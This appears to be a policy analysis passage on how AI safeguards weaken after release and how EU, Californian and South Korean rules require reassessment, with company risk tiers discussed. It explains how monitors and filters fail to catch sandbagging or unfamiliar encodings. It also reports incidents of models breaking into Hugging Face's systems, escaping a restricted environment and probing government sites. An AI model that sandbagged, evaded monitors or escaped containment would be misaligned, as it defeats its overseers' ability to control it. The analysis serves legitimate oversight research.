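*Deep Ignorance* provides the clearest measured example of a new tool causing a safeguard to fail. Adding search changes the filtered model's access to information but not its parameters.

Most other evidence shows that tools make models more capable, which matters because developers choose safeguards to fit what a model can do. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, for one leading model. Its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model was the same. The institute's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an ordinary scaffold needed.

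Outsiders can make similar improvements after release. In late 2024, the best external scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench, a software engineering test, by almost 40% over the strongest model with minimal tools. That gap has since narrowed, though UK AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now add less or the test has become too easy.

More computing time has a similar effect. Standard tests limit how much computing an agent may use on a task, and UK AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks an agent can solve. Suppose a developer gives a model light safeguards because it failed a dangerous task within a fixed limit. A customer who allows ten times as much computing might get the same model to complete the task, and a duty to reassess only when the parameters change would not cover this case.

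Developers may also use a safeguard in settings where it was never tested. Sharma and colleagues tested their filters on a chatbot with preset questions and acknowledge that robustness in other settings remains an open question. An agent that works for hours may issue hundreds of commands that each look harmless, and a filter built to catch forbidden chemistry in an answer has no obvious way to detect their combined effect. Digital Watch reports that in the GPT-5.5 test, the same jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

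### More capable models can be harder to monitor

Developers increasingly have one model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. This depends on the written reasoning including the information the monitor needs. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests of models before release, finds that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

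Earlier experiments on sandbagging suggest how monitoring can fail. A model that sandbags deliberately does badly on a test, so its developer might release it with safeguards that are too weak. UK AISI instructed models to sandbag and tried to detect it with monitors that read the model's output and written reasoning, and with probes that measure its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a complicated task with tools, both lost accuracy.

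Part of the problem may be that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, which a monitor can find hard to distinguish from deliberate failures. These experiments mostly varied the task and not the model's capability, so they support the point about capability only indirectly, through the fact that people give more capable models harder work. UK AISI also thinks that more capable models might do harder tasks while writing down fewer of their steps. As of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had not caught any model sandbagging without being told to.

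Filters can fall behind in the same way. To save money, developers often use a filter that is smaller than the model it guards, and UK AISI warns that a more capable model may understand a language or encoding that the filter does not. A probe like the one in Anthropic's 2026 system should have less of this problem because it reads the guarded model's internal activity, though the developer still has to train a new probe for each new model.

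### Whether safeguards are getting stronger

The answer is probably yes for the best-defended models and biological misuse. The institute's two timings and Anthropic's two generations of filters both support this, and the filters are now cheap enough to run on everything.

Safeguards against other kinds of harm had improved much less by the end of 2025. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reports that it took about 5 hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Biology may be easier to defend because some of its most dangerous information has few harmless uses, so a filter can be strict. In hacking, attackers and security professionals often ask for the same thing, so a stricter filter can wrongly flag more requests, as Anthropic's did with harmless coding requests to Fable 5. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5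 suggests that at least one developer now defends against hacking much better than Davies's 10-minute figure would imply.

The strength of safeguards also varies widely between developers. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It attributes most of the difference to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences, and to which models it chooses to protect. Downloadable models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to Davies.

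A more capable model isn't necessarily better at resisting attacks. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness. A developer that releases a more capable model with last year's defences shouldn't expect the added capability to compensate for outdated defences.

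Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would delay misuse for only a limited time, because downloadable models catch up. In mid-2026, UK AISI found that recent downloadable models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer" because it gives defenders time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software before the same ability becomes cheap and widespread. A safeguard has to hold for those months to be worth much, but skilled attackers have needed only hours to break the ones tested so far. Its value therefore depends mostly on how quickly the developer finds and repairs each breach.

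## When a developer must assess a model again

Because safeguards can weaken after release, the Code and the laws of California and South Korea require developers to revisit their assessments, sometimes on a fixed date and sometimes when something changes. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a developer met a fixed date, but a duty that depends on a change is harder to check because someone, usually the developer, must first decide whether the change was big enough.

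### The duties in the Code

The table lists the duties in the Future of Life Institute copy of the Code.

| Duty | What starts it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Light checks (Measure 1.2) | Trigger points that the developer chooses | At each trigger point |
| Review of the safety framework (Measure 1.3) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it | At least every 12 months after release |
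| Post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5) | Release | Continuous until the developer stops offering the model |
| Model Report update after a change (Measure 7.6) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for the model's risks no longer holds | Before launch if the developer is making the change itself, otherwise within a reasonable time |
| Routine Model Report update (Measure 7.6) | The model is among the developer's most capable on the market | Every six months |

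The light checks can be automated tests, and they don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. A developer might run them every month, after each doubling of the computing power used in training, at the end of a development stage, or before it opens the model to more users. The Code doesn't set an interval, but the developer must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted. Depending on the results, the developer may have to test more widely or carry out a full assessment.

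A developer must carry out a full assessment before releasing a model and whenever a Model Report update is due. It identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. It may reuse earlier work that still applies.

The framework review covers the company's procedures. The company assesses whether its measures suit the models it has and those it expects over the next 12 months. It also lists each time it broke its own rules, with the reasons. The review is due every year, or sooner if safeguards have become "materially less effective" or probably will.

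Much of the evidence for these decisions comes from monitoring after release. The Code lists eleven methods, which a developer must consider but doesn't have to adopt. They include user feedback, bug bounties, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The developer of a downloadable model has no logs of its use on other people's systems, so it must rely mostly on forums, bounties and outside research. The same measure requires developers to give external evaluators access. Monitoring may end when the developer stops offering the model, even if thousands of people still have copies.

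A developer must update its Model Report when its justification for the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, new tools, new uses, more computing time per answer, and serious incidents or near misses. The original report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, if a developer justifies a release partly on the grounds that the model can't run code, giving it that ability later is one of those conditions.

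### Adding a tool to a released model

Suppose a developer released a chatbot in January and in May wants to let it run code on a remote computer. The model's parameters stay the same.

This is still the same model in EU law. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main training run that builds its general abilities, and includes everything the developer does to it afterwards. The developer therefore updates its January report instead of writing a new one. It would struggle to call the change immaterial, because the Code lists "access to additional tools" as an example of a material change.

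The January assessment probably focused on the hacking advice the model could give. With the new tool, the model could scan a network and attempt the attack itself, so the developer needs new risk scenarios and hacking tests with the tool switched on. The developer may be able to reuse more of its biological weapons assessment, if running code adds little to that risk. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so testing alone could take a month.

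The developer must finish the full assessment and the updated report before users get the tool. Unlike a jailbreak that is already public, the tool is a change the developer chooses to make and can delay. If the tool launched first, people could misuse it while the developer was still assessing whether the risk was acceptable. If the risk proved unacceptable, the developer would have to withdraw a feature that customers had started to depend on.

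The AI Office doesn't have to approve the launch. The developer sends it the updated report within five business days of confirming the report. A developer that the office considers to be acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it promptly sends an interim report with its justification. The tool could therefore be in use for weeks before the office sees the full test results.

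### The exemption for similar models

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed (the "safe reference model"). The comparison is between individual versions, so the January version, which lacked the tool, could probably be the reference for the May version.

The May version would have to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The version must score no higher than the January version on quick tests of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not know of any other difference between the versions that would materially raise the risk.

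The tool would probably fail the first condition for the risk of hacking, since a model that carries out an attack itself is a new scenario. But the exemption applies to each risk separately. If the tool made no difference to the risk of harmful manipulation, the developer could skip the external evaluation for that risk. It would still have to update the report and complete the full assessment. To skip the routine six-month update, it would need to show that the version was similarly safe for every risk it had identified.

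Adding a calculator to a model might qualify for the exemption on every risk. It probably wouldn't be a material change anyway, so the exemption would mostly spare the developer from outside testing and the six-month update.

Any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also be a reference, even if it was never assessed under the Code. A developer using it as a reference must know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This rule was practical at the start because no model could have completed the Code's assessment by then. It matters less each year, as new models outscore those from 2025 and can no longer qualify by comparison with them.

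### What California and South Korea require

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the Act, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change to the model doesn't trigger this deadline. The National Law Review instead describes a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change.

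Under a separate duty, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial.

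In the example of the code-running tool, a Californian developer would first check whether the tool counted as a substantial modification under its own criteria. If it did, the developer could publish the report on launch day. The report would summarise whatever assessments the developer's framework required, and the Act sets no minimum for them. Because the Act obliges the developer to follow its framework, it would have to run hacking tests if the framework required them for every new tool, but a vaguer framework might require no assessments.

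South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes a broader duty. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI lifecycle, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The duty applies to AI that was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, uses the most advanced technology, and could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

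The dates are less settled, because the Act leaves the details to a ministerial notice. Under a September 2025 draft summarised by the law firm Baker Botts, companies would report three months after confirmation that they were covered, within one month of a material change or new risk, and then every year. The notice was still a draft in August 2026, when the software industry association BSA asked the ministry, in its *Comments on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), to wait until a wider review of the Act had ended. The review may change the draft deadlines. SB 53's transparency report is due sooner, by the time the developer releases a substantially modified model. But the Korean draft would also require a report when a new risk appeared in a model that hadn't changed, which SB 53's transparency duty does not require.

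### Many small updates

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day through February, with a little more training or a new connection to other software. By March its abilities may be very different, but the company may have judged each change immaterial and reported none of them.

The Code guards against the accumulation of small changes better than its repeated use of "materially" suggests. The test for an update is whether the justification in the Model Report still holds, so a developer would naturally compare the current model with the one described in the report, rather than only with the previous version. Even a light monthly check made this way would measure the accumulated change, however small each step was.

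The six-month rule is stricter still. A developer may skip the routine update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools "have not changed" since the last report. This exception omits the word "materially", so on a literal reading even a small change makes the update due, along with the full assessment behind it. But the rule covers only a developer's most capable models on the market, and a developer can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month. As a result, an older model that millions of people still use might change gradually without a routine report.

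Appendix 2 might also allow gradual change. Suppose each new version scores 2% higher than the last, and the developer treats each increase as minor. After ten versions, the score is about 22% higher, but no single comparison would show this if each version became the reference for the next. The appendix doesn't clearly prohibit such a chain, although the exemption no longer applies if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. A developer could avoid the problem by comparing every new version with the original reference.

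SB 53 has no equivalent of the six-month update for released models. Its yearly review covers the framework, so a company whose criteria apply to one change at a time could go a long time without publishing a new report.

### Retraining another company's model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains another's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is retraining with one third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that is 10²⁵ operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

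A company whose retraining of a model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission argues that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such extensive retraining. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

The amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether its safeguards still work. In the studies that O'Brien and colleagues cite, researchers undid defences against retraining within several hundred training steps. That would greatly change the model's risk, so it might meet the general test in the guidelines while using far less computing power than the indicative threshold, which is one third of that used for the original training. The European Commission leaves less room for this reading in its FAQ, where it states that modifiers become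 providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically" when they exceed that threshold.

If the company that retrains the model isn't a provider, the original developer remains responsible for reassessment. A material change in how people use its model, or a near miss, can require an updated Model Report. If the model is downloadable, the developer may never learn of the change. Retraining on the developer's own servers is easier to deal with, because the guidelines suggest that control over the parameters helps determine who is modifying the model. The original developer might then have to treat a customer's retraining as its own.

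South Korea uses a total instead of a proportion, which can produce the opposite result. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 0.6 × 10²⁵. This adds only about 6%, well below the EU's threshold, but the total now exceeds 10²⁶. If the change also counts as substantial and the other conditions are met, the company must meet all the requirements of Article 32.

BSA objects that this company would have to assess risks from training it took no part in, while the original developer, still below the threshold, would have no duty. BSA proposes limiting the company's duty to the risks of its own changes. That is fair to the company, but it would leave nobody responsible for the risks of the original training unless the law also gave the original developer a duty.

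BSA also complains that the draft notice doesn't define a substantial modification. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives examples, including changes to a model's architecture and retraining that alters its scope or risk profile. The second example is closer to the real concern than a measure of computing power, but harder for a company to check in advance.

### Models used only inside the company

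Kwon and Casper point out that models used internally often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access, for example to the company's code or training runs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

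Andrš warns companies not to assume that the EU AI Act excludes models they never release. Among these, the Act most clearly covers internal versions of a released model, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one pre-training run as one model. The Code's glossary includes the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards.

A model that has its own pre-training run but never leaves the company is much harder to classify. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens the company's job applicants in the EU would probably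 count as placed on the market. It is debatable whether a model that only helps researchers design the next one is "essential" to a product.

Kwon and Casper favour wider coverage. Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's own use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four ways to read the Act as covering internal models and tests them against several objections. The most complex objection involves an exemption for AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption does not extend to speeding up commercial model development, and they are probably right, since a company that uses a model to build its next product isn't using it solely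 for science. However, the guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Covering purely internal models would not necessarily give regulators much information. Kwon and Casper note that signatories to the Code must submit a Model Report when they place a model on the market, so for purely internal models the AI Office would mainly see the general safety framework. This is hard to reconcile with the wide reading of recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, it should also require a Model Report.

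SB 53 is clearer because it mentions internal use directly. A large developer must explain in its framework how it handles catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets. Kwon and Casper call these summaries quarterly, which overlooks the alternative schedule.

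The summaries are exempt from California's public records law and don't have to include the underlying test data. Developers must also describe how they review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper find that neither California's provision nor New York's nearly identical one defines the word. A model can go from a few experiments to everyday work without anyone clearly deciding to use it extensively.

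### A new jailbreak for an unchanged model

A published jailbreak can greatly weaken a safeguard overnight, even if the model has not changed. The Code covers this case because the need for an update depends on whether the justification still holds, whatever the cause. Evidence that makes the earlier assessment "materially inaccurate" is one of the listed grounds for an update. The loss of an effective safeguard can also bring forward the framework review.

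Not every jailbreak would require a new assessment. When a developer judges a model's risks acceptable, it must include a safety margin for people getting around the model's safeguards. A technique that extracts one minor answer may fall within that margin, but a universal jailbreak for biological weapons almost certainly would not. The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 was about a similar judgement.

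The Code requires the developer to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem, but gives no number of days. Some flexibility makes sense, because a company under attack should repair the safeguard before it rewrites a long document. A developer that finds the risks unacceptable must also add safeguards or restrict the model, whether or not it has updated the report.

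Under SB 53, a jailbreak alone doesn't require a new transparency report, because the developer hasn't released a new or substantially modified model. If the developer promised in its framework to reassess after a serious bypass, it must do so. Otherwise, the next fixed date is the yearly review, unless the jailbreak leads to an incident that the law requires the developer to report.

### Who decides what is "material"

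Most of these cases depend on the developer's judgement. Kwon and Casper's main criticism of event-based duties is that the company that would bear the cost and delay of a new assessment also decides whether one is needed. They add that regulators rely on the company's reports to find out what changed, so a wrong decision may go unnoticed outside the company.

The Code limits this discretion. A developer can have "reasonable grounds to believe" something it doesn't actually believe, so it couldn't escape the duty by ignoring strong evidence. The list of examples makes it hard to dismiss a powerful new tool as immaterial. Signatories must also keep records of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, so the office can examine a decision not to reassess. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that the office has begun to use its enforcement powers.

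California relies more on public disclosure. A large developer has to publish its criteria for a substantial modification, so outsiders can compare them with what it later does. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. These provisions work much better against a company that breaks a clear promise than against one that writes vague criteria and follows them.

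The records and the published criteria help only if someone checks them. An investigator can ask for the file on a new tool that the company announced, but has little reason to ask about forty small updates that nobody outside the company noticed. Fixed reporting dates work better here because the developer must report even if it thinks nothing important has happened. The Code could extend that protection by requiring the six-month update for widely used older models and requiring developers to measure every change against the last full assessment.

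## Risk levels at which a company must decide whether to go on

A new risk assessment is useful only if a bad result changes what the company does next. Developers try to ensure this by setting in advance risk tiers, or levels of danger usually defined by what a model can do. When a model reaches a tier, the company must strengthen its safeguards and decide whether to continue, restrict the model or withdraw it.

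The idea is older than the laws. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Companies later promised roughly this at Seoul in May 2024. Each would say at what point a severe risk became intolerable unless adequately mitigated and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that point. In 2025, METR listed conditions for halting development among the elements shared by company safety policies.

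### What Measures 4.1 and 4.2 add

The Seoul signatories could set their thresholds almost however they liked. The Code also lets each company choose, but Measure 4.1 sets conditions. The risk tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though a developer can add other factors, such as the model's tendencies. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers must use tiers for the four risks that every signatory to the Code must examine. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

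In its safety framework, the company must describe in general terms which safeguards each tier requires and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate gives the company time to build safeguards before it needs them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management work before the final training run to reduce the burden. A company that starts later may have to leave an expensive finished model unused while engineers work on its safeguards.

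Reaching a tier doesn't by itself make a risk unacceptable. The company judges the risk with its safeguards in place and must include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests understated its abilities, or the safeguards are "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The Code doesn't define those three words. On a natural reading, a user who jailbreaks a filter circumvents it, an engineer who turns it off by mistake deactivates it, and a model that works around its own controls subverts them.

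Suppose a company decides that a biological risk is acceptable if its safeguards stop at least 90% of serious attempts, and its tests show that they stop 99%. This leaves a margin of nine percentage points. If a new jailbreak lowers the result to 93%, the risk is still acceptable. If the tests had shown 91%, the same jailbreak would probably have made the risk unacceptable. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size.

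Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if it has assessed the risks as acceptable and they can be expected to stay so. The company must explain in the Model Report how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities. The table shows the arrangement presumed sufficient for a large company under the European Commission text.

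| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help manage the risks, assess them and check the work | An executive such as a chief risk officer |
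| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit or a similar person, with outside help where appropriate |

The head of research can own the risks because that person controls the work that creates them. But the executive responsible for monitoring must not also run research, products or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. Someone with a launch date to meet has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably, and may do so without being dishonest. A separate risk officer has less to lose by asking for another month of tests. Banks similarly divide responsibility among the people who take risks, those who check them and the auditors.

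This separation is part of a safe harbour, so a company that arranges things differently doesn't automatically breach the Code. It would have to show that its own arrangement assigns responsibilities clearly and suitably. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) concentrates on this measure because it finds that this one most needs clarification. The report interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. An interpretation based on purpose would probably count against a company whose nominally independent risk officer needed the head of research's permission to run a test.

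Commitment 8 also requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer needs computing power to run the model at full strength and check what it can do. However, none of the four roles includes a veto. The chief executive could go ahead with a launch even if the chief risk officer advised against it and an auditor agreed, provided that the company could justify the risk as acceptable.

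### Three company frameworks

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The 2025 version has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, it must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets SB 53 and the Code. It has three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. In the weapons category, a Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine. A Tier 2 model can help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process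 itself when connected to the right equipment.

This framework differs from the Code in some important ways. It has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires them. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The public document is only a summary, so the version sent to the AI Office may contain tiers for manipulation. OpenAI would also skip a six-month Model Report update if a model's capabilities had not "materially" changed, but the Code's exception does not include that word.

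OpenAI's example of a safety margin is strict. If the company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. This accounts for weak tests but not for safeguards that fail, which the Code's margin must also cover.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind the level the policy required. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under this version, Anthropic would delay development if it believed that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public risk reports.

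Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. The argument is serious, but the new condition could be very hard to meet. If three companies were close together, each could believe that another was ahead, and none would have to delay.

SB 53 permits such a rewrite if the company publishes it along with the reasons for it. The Code, which Anthropic has signed, is stricter, because Measure 4.2 makes no exception for a company whose competitors are going ahead.

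Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its risk tiers Critical Capability Levels. The company sets the alert thresholds in its tests below these levels so that it can respond before a model reaches one. If a model has reached a level, a governance body in the company must approve a safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. In the 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

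On paper, OpenAI's rule for Critical models is probably the firmest of the three on development, because it applies before anyone plans a release. But all three companies have left themselves some room to respond to competitors.

### Does the argument for thresholds hold?

The case for risk tiers depends on four premises: developers can measure danger before it causes harm, they can set the threshold in advance, they will notice when a model crosses it, and the people in charge will then act against their commercial interest. If any one of these fails completely, a tier won't protect anyone.

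Tests that try to measure a model's danger before harm occurs do so indirectly. A model that answers virology questions well may be little help in a laboratory, and one that fails a hacking test may pass it with better tools. OpenAI accepts this and treats the abilities it finds in a single round of tests as the minimum a model can do. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its existing tests had missed unwanted behaviour in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods.

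The best reply is that a developer can measure danger in stages, with a small amount of supervised use between the first tests and wide release. In the same episode, OpenAI was using the model only in a limited, monitored setting, so it could identify the problems, pause access and write new tests. Measuring in stages works less well for a danger that appears only when millions of people use a model, as manipulation might.

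Even when a company sets risk thresholds in advance, their definitions leave much to judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's Tier 3 for cyberattacks if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Experts could reasonably disagree about how many systems count as "many". A company can also change a threshold when a model gets close to it, or abandon the promise attached to it, as Anthropic did.

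A vague threshold is still more useful than none, because outsiders can compare the company's decision with what it wrote earlier. Careful drafting also makes a threshold more useful. For its Tier 2 weapons category, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. If it used the current year as its baseline, each new model would look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and models might never cross the threshold.

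A company may not notice when a model crosses a risk level, because the model may cross it between two rounds of tests or deliberately do badly on them. Under OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, a model is in Tier 3 when monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" its evasion of human control. To place a model in that tier, the company would have to recognize that it had become good at avoiding detection.

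Developers can respond by setting an earlier threshold at a point where their tests still work, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds, and by treating a threshold as crossed when they are uncertain whether it has been. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control already includes the ability to evade detection across many kinds of test. Both responses lead to false alarms. If tests become too weak to rule anything out, every new model will count as dangerous, and managers will be tempted to lower the standard.

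The people who decide whether to go on usually gain commercially from doing so. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Critics have alleged that OpenAI failed to apply its own risk tiers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

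Leaders do have some commercial reasons to stop, since a serious incident can bring lawsuits, new laws and the loss of staff. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links OpenAI's greater caution in September to security incidents, resignations and warnings from former researchers. At a staff meeting, chief executive Sam Altman discussed the idea of OpenAI and rival companies pausing together, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. Such a rule would reduce the disadvantage of stopping first, but the proposal does not set the exact thresholds.

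### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 allow a partial test of this argument. After the July break-in at Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed the remaining jobs one by one.

A few weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical risk tier for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

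On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the larger step, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause.

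Before training resumed, OpenAI made its research environments harder to break out of and extended its monitoring to more work. The earlier monitoring had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses that the company considered most dangerous, so it missed some jobs in which models used tools. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing as the work it covered. The company moved safety research to the safer environments first, and many Astra jobs were still paused in mid-August because engineers had not finished moving them.

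OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause. Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group would have made a recommendation and the leadership would have approved it, but the August announcement doesn't mention either step. The announcement is clearer about future alarms. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff on duty can therefore stop work without first persuading an executive.

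When OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the top tier, its *Path to Astra* described Astra as the first model to receive that designation. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July had therefore done real damage without being placed in the top tier, which is awkward for the theory of tiers. The tier did prompt action on Astra before release, as its designers wanted, but OpenAI had already begun tightening its controls because of the break-in.

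Astra's designation also creates a problem under the Code. OpenAI defines Critical for cybersecurity in almost the same words as Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in its Frontier Governance Framework. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. Unless the AI Office has a fuller version of the framework with another tier, OpenAI would need to define a fourth.

### The second pause

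The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It began after a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented this. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its latest models. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as normal.

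OpenAI's incident report, cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), links the pause to the escape on 20 September. Early coverage could suggest that the cause was instead a separate matter, the unexpected behavior of OpenAI's agents on federal websites during the summer, because Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the pause just hours after disclosing that behavior. But the pause began five days before the announcement, which supports the incident report's account.

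OpenAI considered the escape less serious than its earlier incident but paused a wider range of work. No new risk tier triggered this pause. News reports attribute the decision to the company without naming a person or committee.

OpenAI added controls at two independent layers to close the gap. It also abandoned the affected training run, even though that run already penalised attempts to escape. It planned a new run with further measures to improve the model's behaviour. OpenAI could have repaired the environment and restarted the old run, so its decision to abandon it suggests that it was also worried about what the model had learned.

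| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Hugging Face break-in and evidence that Astra might be Critical | A research model's escape from a restricted environment |
| Main work stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, testing and tool use by the latest models inside the company |
| Who decided | Not named by OpenAI | Attributed to the company |
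| Changes before work resumed | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | New controls at two layers |
| Work that did not simply resume | The largest planned training run, still on hold on 18 August | The affected run, which OpenAI abandoned |

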